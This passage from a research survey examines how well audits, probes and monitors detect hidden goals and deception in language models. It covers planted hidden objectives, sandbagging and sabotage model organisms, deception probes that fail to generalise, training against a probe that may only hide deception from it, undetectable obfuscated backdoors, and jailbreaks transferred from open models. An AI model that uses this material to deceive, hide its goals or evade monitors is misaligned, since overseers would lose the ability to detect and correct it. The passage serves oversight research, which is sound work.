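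In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) look for badly calibrated regions without naming groups in advance. They train a representation of the inputs in which cases with similar errors lie close together, then estimate the error at each point from nearby training cases. In a synthetic test with three clusters, where overall calibration looked nearly perfect, their estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

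They then applied the method to 12 language models on four datasets, for 48 combinations. In 18 of these, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall calibration error, and that region held 41% of the test cases on average. For comparison, they averaged errors over cases with similar raw hidden states (a language model's activations). This mostly recovered the models' general overconfidence and missed the regions where errors had opposite signs. So a test that can read activations may also need training to pick out the differences between them that matter.

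A loose audit could still miss failures of this size. If a model's confidence is six percentage points too high in a region with 41% of the cases, the corresponding test has an advantage of only about 0.025, so the model passes at ε = 0.05.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, form groups from the reasoning a model writes before its answer, not from its hidden states. Their predictor is a separate program that estimates whether the model's answer is correct, and its input includes the written reasoning. Tests that read the reasoning are therefore ordinary sample-access tests, although they use a record of how the model reached its answer.

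One of their examples concerns answers about computer security to which a predictor calibrated by topic gave a 70–80% chance of being correct:

| Written reasoning | Average prediction | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All answers | 76.1% | 74.7% |

These figures imply that the first group makes up about 39% of the answers in the table. Across the whole table, a test that returns 1 only for correct answers in that group has an advantage of about 0.10. A test that ignores the reasoning and returns 1 for every correct answer has an advantage of 0.014, because the two errors almost cancel.

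Fedorova and colleagues tested the approach on Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions. Adding groups based on reasoning to those based on topic lowered the predictor's average squared error by 4.5% to 15.0%. Groups based on reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, even though the procedure never used the topic labels. The method works as long as some property of the written reasoning correlates with the predictor's errors, even if the reasoning isn't a faithful account of the model's internal computation.

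## Questions about the model itself that outcome tests cannot answer

Every test so far checks whether the model's probabilities match what happens. Someone who oversees an AI system may have a different worry, such as whether the model pursues a goal its developers never intended. An outcome test can't settle that, even with access to all of the model's code.

At the code-access level, a test receives the predictor's full description ⟨p̃⟩ along with the file. Genuine and simulated files come with the same description, and only the outcome differs. If a test A ignores the outcome, then

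advantage of A = | Pr[A(i, ⟨p̃⟩) = 1] − Pr[A(i, ⟨p̃⟩) = 1] | = 0

Suppose an auditor has a perfect detector, a program that reads code and returns 1 exactly when the code contains a hidden goal. If the predictor's code contains a hidden goal, the detector returns 1 on every genuine file and every simulated file. Its advantage is therefore 0, and the predictor passes the test. A probe that reads the predictor's activations but ignores the outcome also has advantage 0, whatever it detects.

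The detector can still help an auditor choose a test. Suppose it flags the cases where the hidden goal is active, and a test returns 1 when the goal is active and the outcome is 1. As with any subset test, its advantage depends on how common those cases are and how wrong their predictions are on average. If the goal doesn't make the predictions wrong, the advantage is zero. If it makes them badly wrong, but only after a trigger phrase that occurs in one case in a million, those cases can't add more than 0.000001 to any test's advantage.

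If a predictor matches p* exactly, its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones, so every test has advantage 0, whatever its size. The predictor would pass at all four levels even if its code contained a plan for defrauding the hospital.

### Turning an oversight question into a prediction

An overseer can still use outcome tests by asking a question that has an outcome. For an AI coding assistant, the overseer can ask how likely reviewers are to judge a given action harmful after investigating it, rather than whether the assistant is deceptive. Each case is a proposed action with its context, and the outcome is 1 if the reviewers judge the action harmful. The predictor is a separate program, the *monitor*, which estimates the probability that reviewers will judge each action harmful.

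A smaller monitor can pass white-box tests when the monitor and the assistant are separate programs. Because the assistant isn't the predictor, its activations are part of the record, like a patient's blood results. A probe that reads them is an ordinary sample-access test of the monitor, so the modest size bound for that level applies. Tests that patch the assistant and rerun it don't make the monitor grow exponentially either, since the assistant stays the same while the developer corrects the monitor.

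Suppose 2% of actions are harmful, and the monitor gives every action a 2% probability of being harmful. A deception probe flags 5% of actions, and 30% of those turn out to be harmful. A test that returns 1 when an action is both flagged and harmful will return 1 on 1.5% of genuine files and 0.1% of simulated ones. Its advantage is 0.014, and a developer can use the test to raise the monitor's predictions for flagged actions.

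Someone has to label the outcomes, though, and serious harm is usually rare. If a share r of actions is harmful, no test has an advantage above r against a monitor that always answers 0, so ε has to be well below r. If r is one in a thousand and ε is 0.0001, checking a thousand tests that return 1 only for harmful actions takes about 700,000 labelled actions per round, up to a constant factor, and about 700 of these would be harmful. This estimate multiplies the earlier formula for the number of files by r because the events are so rare. The limit on corrections is about 133,000, even if the monitor starts from the correct average.

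When the monitor blocks an action, nobody observes the consequences, so labels are harder to get. Reviewers can judge the proposed action instead, but the monitor is then trained to predict which proposals look harmful to them.

The cases used in testing must also come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Suppose no kind of case is more than K times as common in deployment as in testing, and reviewers would judge each case the same way in both. A test's advantage in deployment is then a weighted average of the same errors, with weights between 0 and K. Dividing the weights by K gives the advantage, on the original cases, of a second test that skips some of them at random. If the class also contains the second test, the first test's advantage in deployment is at most Kε. If deployment includes cases that never occurred in testing, K is infinite and there is no bound.

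This gap is serious because a model may be able to tell when someone is testing it. Christiano (2026) writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are already fully aware of being evaluated, and that a model that wanted developers to deploy it as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned.

Finally, the guarantee concerns what reviewers conclude, which may differ from what happened. If the assistant hides a security hole so well that the reviewers approve its code, the outcome is 0, and a monitor that predicted 0 was right. The better the assistant is at fooling reviewers, the more confidently an accurate monitor will clear its actions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano directs, works on the theory of AI safety. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes telling "make the world good" apart from "make the user think the world is good"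 as a real technical problem, and says ARC has recently spent very little time on it. Longer investigations of a random sample of actions would give better labels, but fewer of them.

An overseer could also treat each model as a case, with the model's code as the record and whether it turns out to have a hidden goal as the outcome. The detector can now have an advantage, because the code differs between cases. But at ε = 0.1, comparing a thousand detectors requires about 700 models, up to a constant factor, and the auditor must know which of them have hidden goals. An auditor would probably have to plant most of those goals, and planted goals may look different in the code from accidental ones.

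### Correcting a monitor and training against a probe

When a probe finds something wrong, a developer may want to use it for training. Which program the developer trains then matters a great deal.

In Algorithm 1, real outcomes determine the direction and size of each correction. Every update therefore provably lowers D, the average squared distance from p*, and p* stays the same throughout.

Now suppose the developer trains the assistant itself until a deception probe stops firing. This training minimizes

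E[ q(a_θ(i)) ]

where θ stands for the assistant's weights, a_θ(i) for its activations on case i, and q for the probe's score. Nothing in this expression depends on whether the assistant deceives anyone. Someone fitted the probe to the original activations, and training changes them. The score falls if the assistant stops deceiving people, but it also falls if the assistant represents its deception in a form that the probe doesn't recognize. No quantity plays the role of D.

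Three updates brought the predictions of the predictor with the ignored value close to the true outcomes it had looked up. If the developer had instead encrypted those outcomes inside the circuit, the test that exposed them would have lost its advantage, but the predictions would still be 1/2 and D would not have fallen. The guarantee of progress therefore comes from the way Algorithm 1 repairs a predictor, since a predictor can start passing a test without any fall in D.

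According to Christiano, evidence from the last few years has made it look more likely that models penalized for bad behaviour simply try harder to avoid the penalty.

A developer can keep the link to real outcomes by using the probe only to correct the monitor, which leaves the assistant and p* unchanged. If the developer then trains the assistant to lower its monitor scores, the assistant's actions and activations change, and the monitor needs new labelled cases. Training directly against a test would be safe only if the test stayed accurate for every model the training could produce. Alignment Research Center researchers are aiming for something like this. They want to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would cause a catastrophe, make the estimate robust to attempts to fool it, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

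### Proofs about one network's weights

Some formal results do certify facts about a particular network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of a network's inner workings to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on one network certifies a bound for that network. The paper measures the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

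Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had a single layer with one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each number in the input gets. Inspection showed that the head gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, and copied the numbers it attended to.

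There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. A shorter proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. For this architecture, if the network is right on the relevant simple sequences, it must also be right on the more complicated ones built from the same numbers. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with the simple pattern that the researchers found there:

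| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also replace parts with simple patterns | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining error terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Checking the simple sequences takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and loses less than five percentage points.

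Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the worst case. A wrong explanation can therefore produce a weak certificate but not a false one. Among proofs that treated the attention scores as a single pattern, networks that fitted the pattern more closely got tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses this to present compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. Its verifier program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound.

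Assuming the worst case also makes the method hard to scale. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the individual errors were small. But the proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

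An accuracy certificate also falls far short of ruling out a hidden goal. A bound of 95.31% still allows the network to fail on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, which could easily include a rare trigger. The task "return the largest number" is easy to state formally, but nobody has a comparable definition of a hidden goal.

#### Certifying how a network gets its answer

Later work certifies claims about *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a search algorithm and proves that the circuit the algorithm returns meets a chosen standard of faithfulness to the whole network. Removing any single component would make the circuit fail that standard.

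*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) verified a three-connection circuit for closing quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the proof shows that the circuit always selects the right kind of quotation mark and that each connection is necessary for some prompts. It also shows that irrelevant changes to the prompt, or small changes to the final activations, never change which mark the circuit selects. The whole check took 67 seconds.

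The certificate covers a model that Somani rebuilt for the purpose by removing its normalization steps and replacing the attention heads in the circuit with short programs. Circuits extracted from the trained network were often nearly exact but failed on some prompts outside the data used to find them. For a very similar task with brackets, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

Somani's smaller experiments also show how training can undo such a certificate. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, a program replaced one part, and ordinary retraining then restored the right behaviour by bypassing the program. In the large model, Somani trained only parameters whose contribution vanishes when the program is switched off, so this training could not create a new bypass. A developer who trains against a deception probe does not have this protection.

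Other certificates are statistical. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 networks that all solve the same task perfectly, so no outcome test can tell them apart. The experiment copied the activations of some internal units from one run into another and recorded how often the output followed the copied values. The number of units needed to control the output differed between networks.

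Measuring such effects on a sample of prompts can mislead. Treating the measured rates as the true rates produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The paper's certificates contained no such false claim in 3,600 audits of language models. In a deliberately difficult setting, they contained one in 1.4% of 50,000 audits, within the 5% they allow. The certificates are about which units control a specified behaviour, so someone must already know which behaviour to look for.

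### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

No one yet knows whether such explanations exist in general. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) formalizes this idea as a conjecture about circuits.

The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads the circuit and an advice string π, such that:

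- For every circuit with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, treat C as a random shuffle of all 3n-bit strings. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^(−n) of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is roughly

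(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10 this is about 10^(−445). Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For instance, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that there is always such a reason and that a short string can convey it.

Running the circuit on random inputs won't show whether it follows the rule. When n is 100, only about one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the relevant inputs breaks the rule in a typical circuit, so a sample would almost certainly miss them all. ARC's first version of the conjecture, which concerned circuits that always output 1, was too easy because a verifier could try a few random inputs without needing any advice.

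If the second condition required 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. For any puzzle, we can build a circuit that leaves its input unchanged if the first n bits solve the puzzle, and otherwise flips the last n bits. This circuit has property P exactly when the puzzle has no solution. So if a verifier never made mistakes, every puzzle without a solution would have a short proof that it has none.

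Allowing some mistakes avoids this, but it also limits how useful the verifier could be for oversight. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any visible pattern. It has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit of this kind that has the property, and will presumably also accept many that don't. Such circuits are rare among random ones, but someone could deliberately build one to fool V.

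Unlike an outcome test, V compares different circuits, so their code can affect its output. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in the conjecture because a trained neural network also has a surprising property: it predicts its training data far better than a random network does. ARC hopes to find the structure that causes this and use it to estimate the risk of rare failures, even if no human can understand the explanation. If the conjecture is false, ARC researchers say they may lose confidence in this approach and change direction.

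In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) extend work on the conjecture from circuits towards neural networks. They show that wide, deep networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. Otherwise the outputs stay correlated. They propose, as the rare property, that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. They argue that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and we should expect them inside AI models.

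#### Where the conjecture stands

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of December 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, even a weakened version would imply much stronger ones. ARC wrote in June 2026 that its researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

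The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains in *Competing with sampling* that since 2025 it has focused on a more concrete goal, the *matching sampling principle*. Under this principle, a "mechanistic" estimator can always predict a computation's average output at least as well as running the computation on random inputs. Such an estimator uses the computation's structure and does not rely on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour. ARC has a mechanistic estimator that beats sampling for simple neural networks with random weights.

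"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, so ARC tried to find a substitute. The expected squared error of an average over n random samples is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over n = 1, 2, 3, … grows without limit, like log n. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite. If that were true, AI systems could have searched for estimators with this purely formal property. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture. They then checked the counterexample in the proof language Lean. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only a small setback for the wider programme.

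Even a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would show only that a short explanation exists, not how to find one. Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but less than 50% likely that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### Three kinds of guarantee

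Under cryptographic assumptions, as Dunbar and Aaronson note, some behaviours can be hidden in a network so well that no efficient method can find them, even with all the weights. This gives a third kind of result, besides guarantees that a predictor passes tests and certificates for particular models:

| Result | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor passes white-box tests | Every test in a class, for one predictor | Anything in the code that doesn't make its probabilities wrong |
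| A white-box method certifies a property | One formally stated property, for each model where the method succeeds | Models where it fails, which may still have the property |
| No efficient method can find a behaviour | Every efficient method, for models built to hide that behaviour | Whether ordinary training produces such models |

Suppose a program's survival forecasts exactly match the true probabilities p*, but its code also contains an obfuscated plan for fraud. The program passes every outcome test, and someone may be able to prove that its forecasts are accurate, but no efficient algorithm can find the plan by reading the code.

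The cryptographic limit applies to an auditor who sees only the finished weights. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center hope to avoid this limit by watching training and recording each new structure as it enters the weights. They believe probes without this record can't withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

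## What auditors found with and without access to internals

To test what access auditors need, researchers can plant a flaw in a language model and see which auditors find it without being told what it is. Most of these experiments concern the model itself, not whether its predictions match real outcomes. Access to internals helped in some of them, but in the largest comparison the most successful tools needed only the model's text. Classifiers that read activations can be nearly perfect on the kind of data they were trained on but worse than guessing on another kind.

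### A model with a hidden objective

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal, and four teams investigated it. Three of the teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The goal was to exploit flaws in *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment's training on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, with some simplifications. It has three stages:

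1. The model learns from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places.
2. Further training favours answers that exploit these biases, except for five that the researchers hold back.
3. Training on simulated interrogations teaches the model not to reveal the goal.

The replicated model also exploited the biases held back in stage 2, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

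The original study tried two techniques that need only queries. Asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. On the replicated model, both techniques almost always failed after stage 3. Both studies had the same access, so a query technique that works on one model may fail on another with nearly the same goal.

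The original interpretability audit used a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, so some of what it revealed may have come from the autoencoder's training data rather than from the model. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard autoencoder that was not trained on those documents. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that was active when the model recommended a film, added needless decimals or exploited various other biases, and also on the documents describing the biases. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and in the unmodified model the same feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical text. They say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

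In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's original model to an AI agent that could chat with it, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the goal in 13% of runs. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They had developed the agent on this model, so it may do worse on others.

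They say the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. The result is therefore evidence for broad access, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. An auditor who can search documents that describe the flaw has much less need to find it in the activations, and few accidental flaws are described in writing.

### Thirteen sets of tools on the same models

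AuditBench varies the tools while keeping the models and the auditor the same. Sheshadri and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's interests and invented citations. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents describing it, and trained the model not to admit it by one of two methods, which gave 56 models in total.

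The auditor was an AI agent with a chat window and, in all but one set-up, one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the investigation succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each set-up.

| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | Queries | 58.0% |
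| Writing the user's turn, with generated prompts | Queries | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with generated prompts | Queries | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts by the agent | Queries | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Queries | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without that second model, the same tools were no better than plain chat, partly because the agent seldom used them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. Having the second model write prompts raised success by 17 to 23 percentage points with the same access.

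Moving from queries to activations changed the success rate much less, by less than half a percentage point on average across all four kinds of model. With the weaker training against admissions, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points on both kinds.

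Some effects on individual models were much larger than the averages. One planted behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in one of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards AI governance, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. With two of the query tools with generated prompts, it succeeded in 15. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, while writing the user's turn worked in 14 or 15 runs.

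Extra access never hurts under the definitions of outcome indistinguishability, because a test doesn't have to use it. But AuditBench's agent had a limited budget for each investigation and often followed misleading evidence. For example, steering models towards honesty produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. Another model faked solutions to programming problems. The autoencoder found features for programming-contest formats, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

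These success rates don't reflect false alarms, since every model had a planted behaviour and wrong guesses weren't penalised. The set-up may also make some tools look more effective than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow topic leaves traces that are easy to read in the activations, and that raw text continuation works well on models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against admitting the behaviour, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

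#### Secrets in the activations

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with models that use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gives advice that fits a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model had to guess the secret. Starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret is:", let the smaller model guess correctly more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Tools that read activations also helped, but less.

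The control experiment shows that the activations did contain the secret. Applying the same tools to the model as it was before training did not improve the auditor's guesses, except slightly in the setting where that model could already decode the secret instruction. The signal in the other two settings therefore came from the training, not from the auditor's guesswork.

An earlier draft reported much better results for white-box tools on one kind of model. The researchers had trained that model only on data about its secret, which biased its activations towards the secret even in unrelated conversations. When they added ordinary conversations to the training data, the advantage shrank. They also point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of it.

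### Harmless models among the suspects

A fair test of auditors must include models without flaws, because an auditor who flags every model will catch every flawed one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI examined five models, two with a planted flaw and three with odd but harmless behavior. Using transcripts, their own prompts and activation probes, the team classified only one model correctly. They missed one flawed model and flagged all three harmless ones.

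When the auditors could also train the models, they got two out of five right. This second phase gave them another 80 person-hours as well as more access, so the small improvement can't be credited to access alone. Taylor and colleagues say there were too few models for statistical guarantees.

Anthropic tested the procedure it uses to audit its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. These three models had not been trained in concealment. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the false alarm rate well, since an audit that flags three quarters of harmless models would still clear both about once in 16 attempts.

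Developers publish some results of such audits in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model and its tests. For Claude 4, released in 2025, Bricken and colleagues used an agent that relied only on queries and held hundreds of conversations with the model in parallel. It found several of the behaviours described in the system card. When they tested the agent on planted behaviours, it found seven out of ten, although a person had to read through many transcripts to pick them out.

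### Probes that look for deception

In the studies described so far, auditors tried to identify which flaw a model had. A deception probe instead scores each response using the model's activations on that response. If someone labels the responses as honest or deceptive, the label can serve as an outcome, and the probe becomes part of a test that reads activations.

The usual measure is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

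In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a widely used probe by telling a model to act as an honest or a deceptive person and then having it state simple facts. The probe learned to identify from the model's activations which instruction it had received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading, but also flagged honest responses, fiction and role-play as deceptive.

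They then trained the same kind of probe on another model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of responses. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, where models contradict facts they know because of pressure in the prompt, it was 0.374, meaning the probe scored an honest response as more deceptive than a deceptive one about 63% of the time. Reversing the scores would fix this, but an auditor would need labelled responses of the same kind to know to reverse them.

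The instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the layer the probe read accounted for 2.7%. The best single probe raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each set from a collection aimed at different types of deception raised it to 0.797. The researchers used the labels to make this choice, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what an auditor could expect from this collection.

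Probes trained on part of a set and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations did contain enough information to separate deceptive from honest responses. But such a probe may rely on the topics or wording of one set, which would explain why it is so hard to find one that works on all of them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with probes meant to catch misuse of Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Existing designs failed on inputs much longer than those in training, so the researchers built new designs that handle longer inputs. A guarantee of outcome indistinguishability has the same weakness if deployment includes kinds of cases that never occurred in testing.

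#### Lies from training

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lies that a prompt asks for with lies that a model learned in training. Scores are in *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing scores 0.50. On prompted lies, two activation probes and a detector that uses output probabilities had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. On 13 models trained to lie, the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell to 0.52 and the output-probability detector to 0.50. The paper's own probe, which reads the activations after someone asks the model whether it lied, fell to 0.65.

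They tested one kind of lie, about the user's gender, both when a prompt produced it and when training did. Their own probe did well on the prompted lie and failed on the trained one, so the training itself seems to have caused the drop. The older probe failed on both.

A language model that read the reasoning written before each answer still scored 0.82. But the researchers had selected models whose reasoning stated the hidden belief openly, which made this detector's task much easier.

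They also asked the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and similar faults. On 17% to 27% of the questions, it said it had faults that it hadn't been trained to have. Since AuditBench and the replicated hidden-goal model both use Llama 3.3 70B, an auditor can't assume that a confession from one of those models is true.

Fine-tuning a detector doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar lies either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues trained language models to classify whether a response contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, even when the training data covered more types. Larger models that were prompted rather than fine-tuned often did better.

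### The same team with and without internals

*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) proposes comparing a monitor that has access to activations with one that has only text. The comparison measures what the extra access adds, which a probe's AUROC alone cannot show.

A lie-detection contest in July 2026 came close to such a comparison. In its black-box track, detectors could read and continue conversations with the suspect model and use a small trusted model as a judge. The white-box track also gave them access to the suspect model's internals. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports that one team entered both tracks with largely the same method and reached an AUROC of 0.926 without internals and 0.945 with them.

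More access helped this team a little, but the activations may not be the reason. For every response, its white-box method also used the probabilities that the suspect model gave to "yes" and "no" when asked whether its answer was honest. The method used an activation probe only for conversations that involved software tools and contained no factual claims the judge could check. For one model on the harder of the two data sets, the score fell from 0.923 to 0.905 with the added access.

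The contest's three baseline probes averaged between 0.565 and 0.644, well below the 0.758 of a simple judge that read only the text. All five linear probes the team tested ranked responses the wrong way round on at least one unfamiliar data set. But the lies were easier for the judge to catch than they might be in practice, because many were false statements of fact that it could often detect by answering the question itself.

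### Is black-box access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors must guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. Queries also don't let auditors distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it, and they give little help in finding the cause of a fault.

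They recommend *white-box* access to weights, activations and gradients, including the right to fine-tune the model. They also want *outside-the-box* access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. To limit leaks, auditors could work at the developer's offices or through an interface that runs their tools without letting them copy the weights.

Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to find inputs that broke an open model, then trying the same inputs on the closed ones. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can also undo a model's safety training almost completely, which reveals abilities that ordinary queries may not.

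Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm-auditing company, replied on her blog in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). Her audits use all the historical data she can get to see how a system treated real people. She argues that an auditor's job is to find out whether, for example, the system treats Black patients badly. Engineers should locate the cause, she says, and an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a conflict of interest. She doesn't mind how a system reaches its results as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

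The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of access. Casper and colleagues' black-box auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs, which is oracle access. O'Neil mostly describes records of past cases, decisions and results, which is closer to sample access. Casper and colleagues are right that a finite number of queries can't rule out a failure on some untested input. But O'Neil's questions are about averages over groups of people, which an auditor can estimate from a finite random sample to within a known error.

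O'Neil's case is strong for such questions, except that records alone may not be enough. Some faults in a predictor's probabilities show up only when a test can query it about related cases, as in the clique example. Her argument doesn't extend to hidden goals, where a test that ignores the outcome has no advantage. She has since discussed where auditing can create a false sense of security, in a 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* with Kevin Frazier.

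The experiments only partly support Casper and colleagues. Anthropic's agent needed both internals and training data to find the hidden objective, which supports giving auditors both. In AuditBench, however, the best query tools beat every white-box tool. Even they failed in at least 42% of runs, so no tool was sufficient there. Many of the successful techniques also need more access than a public chat window provides, because the auditor writes part of the model's answer or has the model continue text outside a conversation.

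Later results make one of the paper's examples look weaker. Casper and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier can tell a user's politics from the model's activations. If it can't, they argue, this is stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to those politics than any set of examples. But other probes could do much better on a set of responses where the standard deception probe scored below chance, so a classifier may fail because it is the wrong one.

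*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by a team at FAR.AI, still describes white-box methods as the more promising path, because monitoring only a model's text has structural limits. That may prove right for lies that no judge can check, but the detectors tested later in 2026 don't yet show it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit and examining when auditors need more. This position is easier to defend on the present evidence than a claim that either kind of access is enough.

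### From accuracy to advantage

These studies report how well a detector separates lies from honest answers. None of them measured advantage, as defined in outcome indistinguishability, for a stated class of white-box tests on a deployed model. That advantage depends on errors in the predictor's probabilities.

We can still convert some of the results if we assume a very simple predictor. Suppose a share r of responses are lies, and a monitor gives every response the same probability r of being one. A test returns 1 when the detector's verdict matches the label. Its advantage is

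2 · r · (1 − r) · γ

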